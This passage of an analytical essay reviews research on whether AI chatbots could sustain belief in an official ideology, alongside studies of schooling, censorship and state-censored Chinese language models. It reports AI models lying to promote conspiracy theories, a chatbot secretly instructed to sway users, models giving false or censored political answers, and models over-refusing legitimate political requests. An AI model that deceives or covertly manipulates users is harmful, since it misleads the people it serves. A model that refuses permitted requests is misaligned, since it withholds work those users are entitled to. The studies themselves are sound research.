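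Some of these theories are decades old, and an AI can draw on plenty of evidence against them. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested AI conversation on new ones. Within days of the attempt to assassinate Trump in July 2024 and the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, they recruited people who held conspiracy theories about those events. In both experiments, talking to the AI about their theory lowered people's belief in it by about 7 points compared with talking about something unrelated. It also worked better than reading a list of the known facts.

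Republicans believed these theories more strongly on average, but there was no reliable sign that the AI had less effect on them. This is some evidence that political identity doesn't make people immune to argument. However, the beliefs were only days old, and nobody had yet organized their life around them. Average suspicion had started above 60 out of 100, so most participants probably remained suspicious.

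The results for trust were less encouraging for an authority. In the Trump experiment, the AI did not reliably increase trust in the official explanation, perhaps because there barely was one yet. After Kirk's murder, it raised this trust by 5 points compared with an unrelated conversation, but that was not clearly more than the list of facts achieved. People can become less sure of a rival story without becoming much surer of the official one, much as happened in the Soviet campaign for atheism.

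A conspiracy theory also makes different kinds of claims from a creed. An AI can explain that the white trails behind aircraft are condensed water. It has less evidence to offer on whether God answers prayers or history leads to communism. The Soviet scientists who examined holy water had the same difficulty. But people often begin to doubt a doctrine because of facts about prices, scandals or life abroad, and an AI could argue about those, at least when the facts supported its case.

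Family and career ties can help the authority or hinder it. A party official who has begun to doubt may have a salary, a flat and friends that depend on staying loyal, and might welcome a good reason to go on believing. Similar ties would work against an AI trying to convert someone whose parents, spouse and employer all belonged to a forbidden church. Conspiracy believers who change their minds usually have much less to lose than either. Converting committed opponents with AI is therefore probably harder than the experiments suggest, but keeping a wavering official loyal may be easier.

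An authority trying to stop ideological drift would mostly have to deal with people who are wavering. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied people in a similar position. Each participant chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and was randomly assigned to an AI that argued for or against it. In the first of four experiments, the AI was a version of GPT-4o without safeguards and was allowed to lie. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against it, but the difference in size between the two effects could be due to chance.

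So AI can strengthen a belief about as well as it can weaken one, even when the belief is false. But although the average shifts were similar, large shifts towards the theory were less common. Only 7 per cent of people moved 40 points or more towards it, while 16 per cent moved that far away. The AI persuaded many people that the theory might have some truth in it, but seldom made them firm believers. Commitment to an official ideology would require more than this, especially from people whose daily lives gave them reasons to doubt it.

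Lying also mattered more here than in the British policy experiments. When Costello and colleagues told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it still weakened conspiracy beliefs by 11 points but strengthened them by only 4.6. True claims can usually be found for both sides of a policy debate, so adding false ones makes little difference, but few true claims support a false theory. An authority whose doctrine conflicted badly with the evidence would therefore need an AI that would deceive people. One newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories, but a state could train its own. That model would also have to seem impartial, since *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people find a chatbot less convincing if they think it takes sides.

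The new beliefs were easy to undo. In another conversation after the first experiment, participants learned that the AI had misled them and saw its false claims rebutted one by one. Their belief in the theory fell by 19 points, to below where it had started. A state that kept people loyal with false claims would have to keep them from having such a conversation with an AI it did not control.

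## How long persuasion lasts and whether repetition adds up

The effect of a conversation can fade even if nobody rebuts the AI's claims. People forget what they heard, listen to others and often return to something close to their old opinion. Premise 4 requires an authority to keep people believing all their lives and then to pass the belief on. Whether it could keep them believing that long depends on how fast a persuasive effect fades, and on whether a second conversation adds to what is left of the first or only restores what was lost.

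### What remains after weeks and months

A little over a third of the effect of a political conversation seems to remain after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned some of their British participants again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o, and found that 36 per cent of the effect remained in one set of conversations and 42 per cent in another. Vargiu and Nai report that roughly a third of the effect on American voters' preference between Trump and Harris was left after a month.

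*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* has the longest follow-up so far. In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back, and 2,782 people rated the same policies again, typically ten months after their conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. People from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation. Those who had talked to the AI or to a canvasser no longer gave detectably more to Save the Children than the comparison group.

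The remaining effect was 1.9 points, but it could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3. It still suggests that some people had changed their minds, because people who had only wanted to please the researchers would be unlikely to keep doing so ten months later. The AI kept at least as large a share of its initial effect as the humans did. The researchers had thought the AI's effect might fade faster, because its long, rapid messages gave people little chance to think about each claim.

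Some beliefs stay changed for longer. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, found that a conversation reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 per cent and that the reduction lasted at least two months. Perhaps this is because few people around the participants were arguing for the theory, whereas news and party loyalties keep pulling people back to their old views on policy. If so, belief in an official doctrine would last longer in a country where nobody contradicts it than in one where daily life does.

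Results from other follow-up studies differ even over the first two weeks. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats felt warmer towards Republicans after a five-minute chat with a bot that explained how Republicans think about environmental policy, but most of the effect had gone a week later. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an effect on moral judgements that lasted at least two weeks. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) found that an increase in people's readiness to admit they might be wrong had not faded after 14 days, though few defenders of an official ideology would want to encourage that trait.

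A single follow-up measurement can't show whether an effect fades steadily or drops quickly and then levels off. In a pilot for a larger experiment, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla measured one effect seven times (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026). For nine days in July 2026, their chatbot told some users that social media was good for mental health and gave others a balanced account. The difference between the groups was 0.17 standard deviations during the pilot, 0.10 three weeks later, between 0.06 and 0.08 over the following weeks, and 0.03 after about nine weeks, when it was no longer distinguishable from zero.

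The effect therefore seems to have faded quickly at first and then more slowly, although each figure is uncertain enough that the levelling off could be due to chance. The change in people's impression of what scientists think lasted better than the changes in most of their other answers. Users who had heard the favourable account were less likely to say that scientists agree social media is harmful, and more than half of that difference remained eight weeks later. An authority might find it easier to give people a lasting false impression of what experts believe than to keep them enthusiastic about a policy.

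### A simple model of upkeep

The effect of one conversation wears off, so an authority would have to keep repeating the conversation. Suppose a person has one conversation a month, each moves them 12 points towards the official view, and 40 per cent of the accumulated effect survives until the next. A month after the first conversation, 4.8 points are left, and the second raises the total to 16.8. That falls to 6.7 before the third raises it to 18.7.

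The gains get smaller each time because a larger effect loses more points in a month. If *d* is the effect of one conversation and *r* is the share that survives a month, the high point levels off at *d*/(1 − *r*), which here is 12/0.6, or 20 points. It will never exceed that, however long the authority continues. Just before each new conversation, the effect is down to 40 per cent of the high point, or 8 points.

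The ten-month follow-up suggests something very different. If an effect shrinks at a constant rate from 12.9 points to 1.9 in ten months, about 82.6 per cent of it survives each month. With that rate, the same formula gives a high point of about 69 and a low point of about 57. An effect that large would turn most people who began in the middle of the scale into firm supporters.

Both follow-ups fit a curve in which 40 per cent of the effect is left after the first month and 89.5 per cent of the remainder lasts through each later month. At a constant rate of 40 per cent kept each month, almost nothing would be left after ten months, and at 82.6 per cent, far more would be left after one month than Hackenburg and colleagues found.

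| How the effect fades | Left of 12.9 points after 1 month | Left after 10 months | High point with monthly 12-point conversations | Low point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% survives each month | 5.2 | less than 0.01 | 20 | 8 |
| 82.6% survives each month | 10.7 | 1.9 | 69 | 57 |
| Fast at first, then slow | 5.2 | 1.9 | 58 | 46 |

The third row looks best for the authority because it fits the data and still gives a large effect, but it combines results from two studies that used different models and issues. It also depends heavily on a small number that nobody has measured precisely. With the constant rate in the second row, using 0.4 points instead of 1.9 would lower the peak from 69 to 41, and using 3.3 would raise it to 94.

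All three rows also depend on effects adding up in full, which can't happen at the higher values. Someone who already rates a policy at 60 out of 100 has only 40 points left to gain. The second conversation will probably repeat some of the first, and the people who were easiest to persuade will already have shifted their views. At the other extreme, each conversation might only restore the original 12 points. With 40 per cent of the effect surviving the month, it would fall to about 5 points before the next conversation returned it to 12.

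How much it helps to talk to people more often depends on whether the effects add up. If they do, weekly conversations would push the effect to a peak of about 63 points, even at the pessimistic rate of 40 per cent a month. Otherwise, they would just keep the person closer to 12 points all the time.

Monthly conversations would not require AI. At 14 minutes each, they take less than three hours of a person's year. A state the size of East Germany could have held them with about 29,000 full-time persuaders, each talking for 1,600 hours a year, and the Stasi employed three times that many people. Weekly conversations would have needed about 125,000 persuaders. Finding tens of thousands of officials who could argue as well as champion debaters would have been harder, so AI might add more to the quality of such a campaign than to its reach.

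### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez and colleagues studied what happens when people use a biased chatbot for ordinary purposes, without being told to discuss politics with it. They built their own chatbot, with web search, voice and the other features of commercial products, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for four weeks before the experiment began, and their average trust in it rose slightly during that time.

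The researchers then divided 3,160 people at random into three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The chatbot was told to do this in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted naturally. Another 1,106 used the chatbot without these instructions. The remaining 632 did too, but they also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end. Everyone received $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

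The researchers expected basic income to be an easy subject because most Americans have no firm opinion about it, it doesn't divide the parties neatly, and it is relevant to everyday questions about work and money. They thought almost everyone in the covert group would come across it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story to everybody's home page and suggested economic topics for conversation. Even then, 40 per cent of the covert group never saw the chatbot mention basic income.

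At the end, covert persuasion had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert campaign would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The covert campaign's effect could easily be due to chance. Surveys taken in seven of the eight weeks never detected an effect from it or any sign that one was growing.

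This is weak evidence against repetition because there was very little repetition to test. The average person in the covert group had only 1.2 conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side, and more than half had none. The passages that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The experiment shows how hard it is to slip a political message into conversations about other things, but it didn't test the effect of eight weeks of daily argument.

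Limited exposure explains only part of the weak effect. Velez and colleagues estimate that even among people the chatbot did argue with, the effect was about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. They also used people's earlier chats to predict who would give the chatbot the most opportunities to persuade them. The third of users predicted to give the most had 1.9 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.8 for the third predicted to give the fewest, but there was no sign that their views shifted more. An increase from about one brief mention to about two may be too small to produce a detectable difference.

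Fading may also have contributed. The effect was about 0.10 standard deviations among people who had given the chatbot an opening within a day of the final survey, and 0.06 among those who had given it one within a week. This is what one would expect if the effect of a short remark wears off within days, but these people were not randomly selected, and those who talk about money every day may differ from other users.

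The covert group were more likely than people with the ordinary chatbot to say that their chatbot felt biased and was trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences were all small, at about an eighth of a standard deviation or less, and the covert group trusted the chatbot as much as the others did and sent it about as many messages. A company that tried covert persuasion might lose a few customers and persuade users very little.

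People noticed the bias far more in the open conversation, which they rated 1.3 standard deviations more biased than a neutral chat, but it still changed their opinions. An authority evidently doesn't need to hide its persuasion to change people's opinions.

### What changes if people have to listen

A state that can compel attention would escape several of these limits. It could require weekly conversations about the official economic doctrine at school or as a condition of employment, rather than waiting for someone to mention their rent. If it had banned rival chatbots, users who disliked its own could not switch. Velez and colleagues point out that outsiders could detect covert persuasion by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions, but a state could forbid such tests or ignore the results. For this kind of state, the effect of the open conversation is a better guide than the effect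 of the covert campaign.

People can be forced to attend sessions without listening. Chinese employees wrote scripts to collect points in the party's study app, and people required to chat with an official AI could have another AI write their answers. The state could hold the sessions in supervised rooms, but a bored or resentful person could still type whatever would end the session soonest. Nearly all participants in the persuasion experiments were paid volunteers, so the results are weak evidence of how a captive audience would respond.

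Compulsion also does not stop the effect from fading between sessions. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks after the first, which might have shown how quickly the effect of an open conversation about basic income fades, but they cancelled it when the covert effect proved so small.

A doctrine also covers more than one policy. If an authority had to defend twenty contested claims and each needed a 14-minute conversation every month, each person would spend nearly five hours a month on them. Less time might be enough, because beliefs can influence one another. Costello and colleagues found that arguing against one conspiracy theory also reduced belief in others that the AI had never mentioned. An authority might similarly defend a few central claims and let people infer the rest, though a successful attack on a central claim could then weaken belief in the others too.

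### Keeping believers

Most of these experiments test whether people can be moved to a view they did not hold. An authority that wants to prevent ideological drift mainly needs its subjects or members to keep accepting a doctrine they already hold, at least to some extent.

The election experiments offer some evidence on whether AI can maintain existing support, because many participants talked to an AI that supported the candidate they already preferred. These conversations had little effect on their preference, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. They did make American supporters more likely to say they would vote, by 2.6 points out of 100 for Trump's supporters and 2.4 for Harris's, according to the supplement to *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*. Talking to an AI that supported the opposing candidate changed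 people's preferences but did not measurably change their likelihood of voting.

Much of the difference arises because at least half of Trump's supporters were already 100 per cent certain they would vote, so they could not move higher on the scale. Among his less certain supporters, those who talked to the pro-Trump AI ended up 4 points more likely to vote than those who talked to the pro-Harris one. The corresponding gap among Harris's less certain supporters was 5 points.

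Results elsewhere were mixed. In Canada, neither candidate's supporters were detectably more likely to vote after hearing the AI argue for their own candidate than after hearing it argue for the other. In Poland, the AI made supporters of Rafał Trzaskowski, the liberal presidential candidate, more likely to vote, but not supporters of his main opponent, Karol Nawrocki. So AI can make existing supporters more active, as it did when it asked people to sign petitions, but not reliably.

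None of this shows whether the supporters became less likely to give up their belief later. A believer who answers 100 before and after a conversation may or may not have gained an argument that will prevent a crisis of faith five years later. To find out, researchers would have to strengthen the belief of some supporters, leave others alone, and see which of them gave it up when they later met reasons to doubt it. Research on inoculation, which warns people about misleading arguments in advance, does this over short periods.

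A direct test of whether AI persuasion can maintain belief would need either very many people or a lot of time. Suppose 90 per cent of a population believe a doctrine and the share falls by half a percentage point a year. Even if a weekly AI conversation stopped the decline, after one year 90 per cent of the people who had the conversations would believe the doctrine, compared with 89.5 per cent of those who didn't. Researchers would need about 58,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. After ten years the gap would be 5 points and about 700 people per group would be enough, but the researchers would have to keep the experiment running all that time and stop people from dropping out.

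Maintenance might be easier than conversion, because each conversation would have to undo only a little drift. But in the upkeep model, once the monthly cycle has settled, the conversations only hold people a fixed distance above where they would otherwise be. If their underlying commitment keeps falling by one point a year, a programme that always adds at least 8 points makes up for eight years of decline. After that, people's commitment dips below its starting level each month before the next conversation, and the dips get deeper every year. A programme that added 46 points would make up for 46 years of decline, which is much of a person's adult life, but the underlying decline would continue.

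To stop belief from fading, the conversations would have to work better on people who had drifted further away. There is some evidence that they do. People who disagree with a policy usually move further towards it than people who already support it, partly because they have more room to move. In the experiments that compared AI with human persuaders, the AI's lead was 8.7 points among people who began with fairly low agreement and 3.7 points among those who began with fairly high agreement. Small losses of belief might therefore be partly self-correcting, since each would make the next conversation more effective.

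AI persuasion could probably counter drift from an official creed only up to a point. Someone who has drifted far enough may think of themselves as an opponent, and American partisans who heard the case for the other candidate moved by only a few points. The cause of the drift also matters. If people are losing faith because wages have been falling for ten years, the AI has to explain away a larger fall every year. If a single scandal has shaken them, persuading them may get easier with time.

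### How little is known about repetition

Hardly anyone has tested repeated persuasion by AI, and the existing tests last days or weeks. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), one of the longer ones, had Italian adults talk to the same AI once a week for four weeks about the same topic, which was climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. After each conversation, people reported how much it had changed their opinion and how convinced they still were of their original arguments.

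These data can show whether people reported more change in the fourth week than in the first, but not how much of that change the AI caused, because no comparison group talked about something else. The AI was instructed to point out fallacies in people's arguments and had no fixed position to win them over to. Only 770 of the 2,644 people who registered finished all four conversations and passed the quality checks, and those who stayed may have been unusually fond of arguing with an AI.

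*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes another four-week study, in which people judged whether news items were true, sometimes with an AI's help. The AI corrected their mistakes during the conversations, and its influence may have grown from week to week. But people got worse over the weeks at judging new items without it afterward. Fatigue may explain some of this decline, or people may have come to depend on the AI's answers without learning how to reach them.

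An authority might not mind that the effect of each answer fades if people ask its AI again whenever they are unsure. Repeated contact can also change how people deal with an AI. In the five-day advice study by Akbulut and colleagues, repeated contact explained several of the changes over time better than personalisation did. But influence through repeated answers lasts only as long as people keep asking. People who depended on the AI for every answer might have few arguments of their own to rely on if it broke down or they began to distrust it.

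*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* lists repeated conversation as one of the main things still to test. People often took part several times, but within each study they discussed a different issue each time, so the results don't show what happens when someone hears the same case for years.

Churches have been running something like that experiment for centuries, though without a comparison group. In the 1970s most Irish Catholics still went to Mass every week and could hear the same teaching from the same institution for decades. Many kept their faith for life, but it is impossible to tell how much of that was due to repetition and how much to family, habit and the lack of alternatives. Attendance later fell anyway, and people who stopped going no longer heard the teaching at Mass.

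## Schooling, censorship and controlled information

Irish Catholics heard their Church's teaching for decades, but from the 1950s many of them could also watch the BBC. A state or church with more control over what people see and hear could keep them from comparing its teaching with other views, instead of having to persuade people who had heard both. This would help with the part of premise 4 that concerns new generations, because children start school with few settled opinions. It would also help with premise 5, because the state or church would not have to refute arguments that hardly anyone had heard.

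People find it hard to allow for information they never receive. Suppose a country has ten steelworks and five met their targets last year. The newspaper reports all five successes and one of the failures. Every report is true, but a reader who takes them as a fair sample will think that five out of six steelworks succeeded. A suspicious reader may guess that the paper is hiding failures, but can't tell how many.

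### A new politics textbook in China

Between 2004 and 2010 China replaced its high-school politics textbooks, a few provinces at a time. The government wanted the new books to change what students believed, and one of their writers expected them to "influence an entire generation of young people". In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University in 2013 to test whether the books had changed students' beliefs.

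The new textbooks taught that the government's authority came from the rule of law. They encouraged people to take part in politics, but only in an "orderly" way under the party's leadership, and they warned that markets left to themselves cause waste and instability. The college entrance exam covered the new material, so students had a strong reason to learn it.

Students who entered high school just before their province changed its books used the old ones for three years, and those who entered a year later used only the new ones. Comparing these two year groups within one province could be misleading, since young people's opinions may have been changing anyway, so Cantoni and colleagues also compared the same year groups in provinces that kept their books. Suppose that students' average rating of Chinese democracy rises from 5.0 to 5.6 out of 10 in a province that changes its books, and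 from 5.1 to 5.2 in one that doesn't. The estimated effect of the new books is then 0.5 points, the difference between the two rises.

Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, thought bribery less common, saw China as more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. In a summary for the economics research website VoxEU, Cantoni and colleagues put the shift in views of Chinese democracy at about a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with a tenth for having parents in the Communist Party. The new books persuaded about one in five of the students who would not otherwise have held the views the government wanted.

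A single open conversation with a chatbot about basic income had a larger effect, 0.36 standard deviations. But the researchers measured that effect soon after the conversation, whereas the Chinese students had left school about ten months to four years before the survey. In the longest follow-up of AI persuasion, most of the effect had faded after ten months. The Chinese study also compared two official textbooks, so it measured only the added effect of a revision, and schooling as a whole may have a larger effect.

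Some of the lessons failed. Students' views of ethnic minorities hardly changed, and they became, if anything, less willing to protect the environment, perhaps because they associated it with slower economic growth. The evidence on behaviour was also mixed. Students who had used the new books invested less in stocks and bonds, which is consistent with distrust of markets, but their political activity did not clearly differ. This is weak evidence either way, because students in Beijing have few chances to be politically active.

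Peking University students are also an unusual group. They won their places by mastering exam material, which may have made them easier to influence through it, but they have a reputation for criticising the government and could find other opinions online. Some may have given the answers they thought officials wanted to hear. However, their answers about trust in officials varied more than the general population's, so they probably weren't just repeating the textbook.

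The reform took six years partly because provinces first had to train teachers and prepare materials. An AI tutor could switch to a new lesson overnight and check whether each pupil had understood it. The state would still need the exam, or something like it, to give pupils a reason to pay attention.

### Nazi schooling half a century later

The Chinese students were still young when they answered the survey. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) tests whether childhood indoctrination can last a lifetime, using German surveys from 1996 and 2006, more than fifty years after the Nazi state fell.

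Nazi schools taught racial hatred in every subject. *Taught to hate* (2015), Voigtländer and Voth's summary of their research, quotes a mathematics exercise that called Jews "aliens" and asked pupils to calculate the Jewish share of the population. Young people also had to join the Hitler Youth, which devoted much of its teaching to race.

Voigtländer and Voth counted people as committed anti-Semites if they chose 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale for each of three questions, such as whether Jews had too much influence in the world. About 10 per cent of Germans born in the 1930s met this standard, compared with about 3 per cent of those born after 1950. People born in the 1920s also had more negative views of Jews on average, but the men among them were no more likely to be committed anti-Semites. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that many of the most fanatical young men had volunteered for the Waffen-SS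 and died in the war.

The teaching worked best where it agreed with what people already believed. Several German parties campaigned mainly against Jews between 1890 and 1912. Where they had won 10 percentage points more of the vote, the share of committed anti-Semites was about 4 points higher among people born in the 1930s, but less than half a point higher among other Germans. Local differences in the number of radios and cinema seats did not seem to matter.

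Germans born in the 1930s also lived through bombing, defeat and occupation as children, and comparing birth years can't separate the effects of these experiences from those of school. But it's hard to see why these experiences would have increased anti-Semitism more in places that had voted for anti-Semitic parties before 1914. Schooling and the Hitler Youth explain that pattern better.

This is much stronger evidence of a lasting effect than any experiment with AI has produced. However, about nine in ten people born in the 1930s were not committed anti-Semites by this strict measure, and the surveys show that a prejudice survived, not that loyalty to the Nazi state did. Unlike ideological commitment, a prejudice may require no sacrifice from the person who holds it.

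The regional pattern suggests a risk for an authority that relies on schools to prevent ideological drift. School and home reinforce each other while most parents believe the doctrine. If parents begin to doubt it, the lessons lose some of that support just when the authority needs them more. Soviet teachers of atheism had this problem from the start because many of their pupils came from religious families.

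### Uncensored internet for students in Beijing

Adults can look for other opinions unless the authority blocks access or makes sure that few people want to look. China blocks many foreign websites, and in the mid-2010s these included 9 of the world's 20 most popular news sites. People could get round the blocks with tools that cost at most $25 a month, but only about 3 per cent of Chinese internet users regularly bought them.

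Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, studied 1,800 university students in Beijing for 18 months and gave some of them such a tool free of charge. Access alone did very little. Nearly half of the students who received the tool never used it, and fewer than 5 per cent used it to read foreign news, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*

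Other students received the tool and four months of encouragement. The researchers first sent them newsletters about foreign websites, then offered small rewards for answering news quizzes. These students went from almost never reading the Chinese edition of *The New York Times* to reading it for 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading foreign news after the rewards stopped. By the end, about 23 per cent of those who had newly discovered the uncensored internet were paying for access themselves.

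According to the Stanford summary, those few minutes a week lowered students' trust in the government by about 21 per cent and their ratings of the country's economic and political performance by about 1.3 points on ten-point scales. The students were also 64 per cent more likely to plan to study abroad, though no more likely to plan a protest. Most had already known that the state censored the media, but this had not been enough for them to correct their picture of the country.

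The students kept reading foreign news after the rewards ended, so fear can't have kept many of them from reading it before. Chen and Yang think the students had underestimated how useful foreign news would be. Censorship had kept them from finding out, so it reduced demand as well as supply.

What the students learned spread slowly. If one of them read foreign news and knew about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. Chen and Yang calculate that Chinese censorship could survive even if many more students had free access. If all students had access and were also encouraged to read foreign news, though, enough of them would start reading it to inform the rest. This calculation leaves out the government's response, which would probably be to block the tools or punish their users.

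A foreign chatbot could provide such encouragement by accident. A student who would never open a foreign newspaper might ask a chatbot for help with an essay about Hong Kong, and the answer could mention the protests there. This is less likely for students in China, which began to block ChatGPT in February 2023. The effect might also be smaller than a censor fears, because Velez and colleagues found in their covert campaign that people seldom bring up politics with a chatbot.

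### West German television in East Germany

East Germany could not keep out West German television, and by the 1980s between 85 and 90 per cent of the population watched it regularly. Kern and Hainmueller (2009) found in *Opium for the Masses* that watching it made young East Germans more content with their government. Many historians and politicians have assumed instead that it undermined the regime by showing people a richer and freer country.

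Kern and Hainmueller used geography instead of comparing viewers with non-viewers, because people who disliked the regime may have been keener to watch West German television. Hills and distance kept the signal out of most of the Dresden district. About a year before the Berlin Wall opened, the Leipzig youth institute surveyed 3,564 people, most of them teenagers and young adults, in the Dresden district and seven others. In the Dresden district, 64 per cent never watched West German television, compared with 2 per cent in the other seven.

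If the districts were otherwise alike, differences in opinion between Dresden and the rest should come from television. But some people would have watched it, or avoided it, wherever they lived. About 62 per cent would have watched only if they lived where they could receive it, so dividing the difference in opinion between districts by 0.62 gives the effect on those people. A difference of 0.13 points, for example, implies an effect of about 0.21.

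Access to West German television raised East Germans' agreement with pro-government statements by roughly 0.2 points on a four-point scale. It also raised agreement with the Marxist-Leninist worldview, which West German broadcasters did not promote. Viewers were also much more satisfied with how they could spend their free time. Kern and Hainmueller conclude that people watched mainly for entertainment, and that this escape made life under communism more bearable.

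Other records support them. In 1988 the Dresden district had 16.4 new applications to emigrate per 1,000 residents, more than twice the average for the eight districts. In the town of Weissenberg, where residents had illegally installed a satellite dish, party officials and the mayor reported that everyone who had applied to emigrate had withdrawn their application. They may have exaggerated, because they were pleading to keep the dish. In August 1988 the Politburo lifted almost all restrictions on private dishes.

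West German television probably affected viewers' contentment more than their ideological commitment, since game shows and crime dramas are unlikely to have persuaded anyone of Marxism. The study also compared people with and without reception at only one point in time. If viewers elsewhere told relatives in Dresden what they had seen, West German television could have weakened belief throughout the country without creating a difference between districts. It may also have been one source of the Leipzig pupils' growing impression that West Germans felt at ease in their own state.

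During the revolution of 1989, West German news broadcasts showed the protests to East German viewers. Kern later compared counties with and without reception and found no evidence that the broadcasts had helped the protests spread, according to The Monkey Cage (2011), a political science blog. The contentment that television had created also did not save the state.

An authority may gain by letting in foreign entertainment while blocking foreign news. In East Germany, viewers received both through the same aerial. AI could make the two easier to separate, because a state could use it to produce its own varied entertainment at low cost.

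### Chatbots as the main source of answers

A search engine normally offers a list of pages, so someone who distrusts one can open another. A chatbot usually gives one answer, and the user can't easily see what it leaves out. It can also answer follow-up questions, so a curious person may never need to look elsewhere. If people come to rely on one chatbot for homework, health and news, whoever controls it will influence far more of what they read than a newspaper editor could.

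Developers can control what a model says by choosing the text it learns from, training it to avoid certain subjects or describe them in an approved way, and filtering questions and answers while people are using it. Filters are the easiest of these to notice. In an example from *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), a request to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 about a sensitive topic returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk".

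China regulates all of these stages. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in effect since August 2023, require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that encourages people to overthrow the socialist system or harms the country's image. Companies must use lawful training data, and they must screen answers and retrain their models to prevent forbidden content. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment and registration with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before launch. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*.

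In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. The table gives the share of questions asked in Chinese that the models refused to answer.

| Model | Tested in | Refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (China) | 2023 | 60 |
| DeepSeek (China) | 2025 | 36 |
| Ernie Bot (China) | 2023 | 32 |
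| ChatGLM (China) | 2023 | 10 |
| Five American models | 2023 and 2025 | 0 to 3 |

Refusals at least show users that a subject is forbidden, and some may then look for the answer elsewhere, but omissions and false answers don't give this warning. When asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model left out the system that blocks foreign websites and said that the government manages the internet according to law. Another described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. The false description may have been an ordinary error, since the American models also got 6 to 10 per cent of answers completely wrong, though DeepSeek's rate was higher, at about 22 per cent.

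Pan and Xu can't prove that the regulations caused these differences, but they have some evidence. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on less sensitive political questions, so the Chinese models were not just worse at answering questions in general. Asking in English instead of Chinese made less difference than switching to a model from the other country, so the language of the training text can't explain everything. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was the only one tested in a version from before the regulations took effect.

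Controls like these interfere very little with everyday work, so an authority can evidently censor a model's political content without making it useless for tasks such as financial analysis. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that eight models from Chinese providers refused only 18 of 23,736 attempts at questions about company finances. All three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quoted a speech by Xi Jinping.

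Users could escape some of the controls by running a model elsewhere. In the same test, another Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, refused 20 questions on its native service but answered all of them through a different provider. Anyone with suitable equipment can download such a model and run it without the service's filters, though it would still avoid whatever its developers trained it to avoid. A state could ban this, but it would be easier to make the approved chatbot free and put it on everyone's phone. Evidence from the Beijing students suggests that few people would bother to replace it.

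A country's political restrictions can also affect users elsewhere. The *Fortune* article *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes how the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten commercial models, most of them American. Testers in Australia asked for political criticism, such as protest flyers. The models refused 34 per cent of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 per cent of requests about five freer ones. Some refusals cited laws against insulting a monarch, which did not apply to the person asking. Two models refused nothing, so developers can evidently avoid such refusals.

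### State media in the training data

A government can influence a chatbot without any power over the company that makes it. Models learn from text on the internet, and in a country with controlled media, the state has written or approved much of the text about politics and removed some dissenting text.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched a large public collection of training text for passages that matched articles scripted by the Chinese government or distributed through its study app, Xuexi Qiangguo. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which was 1.64 per cent of the Chinese part of the collection and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, up to 24 per cent matched. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known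 government or news sites, because other websites had copied the text. A developer who excluded official sites would therefore leave most of the matching documents in the training data.

Waight and colleagues tested how such text affects a model by giving extra training to Llama 2, an openly available model originally trained on little Chinese text. After only 6,400 government-scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Other state-controlled news on similar subjects and ordinary Chinese web text had weaker effects. The model had originally called China an autocracy, but after 64,000 scripted articles it called China a democratic country.

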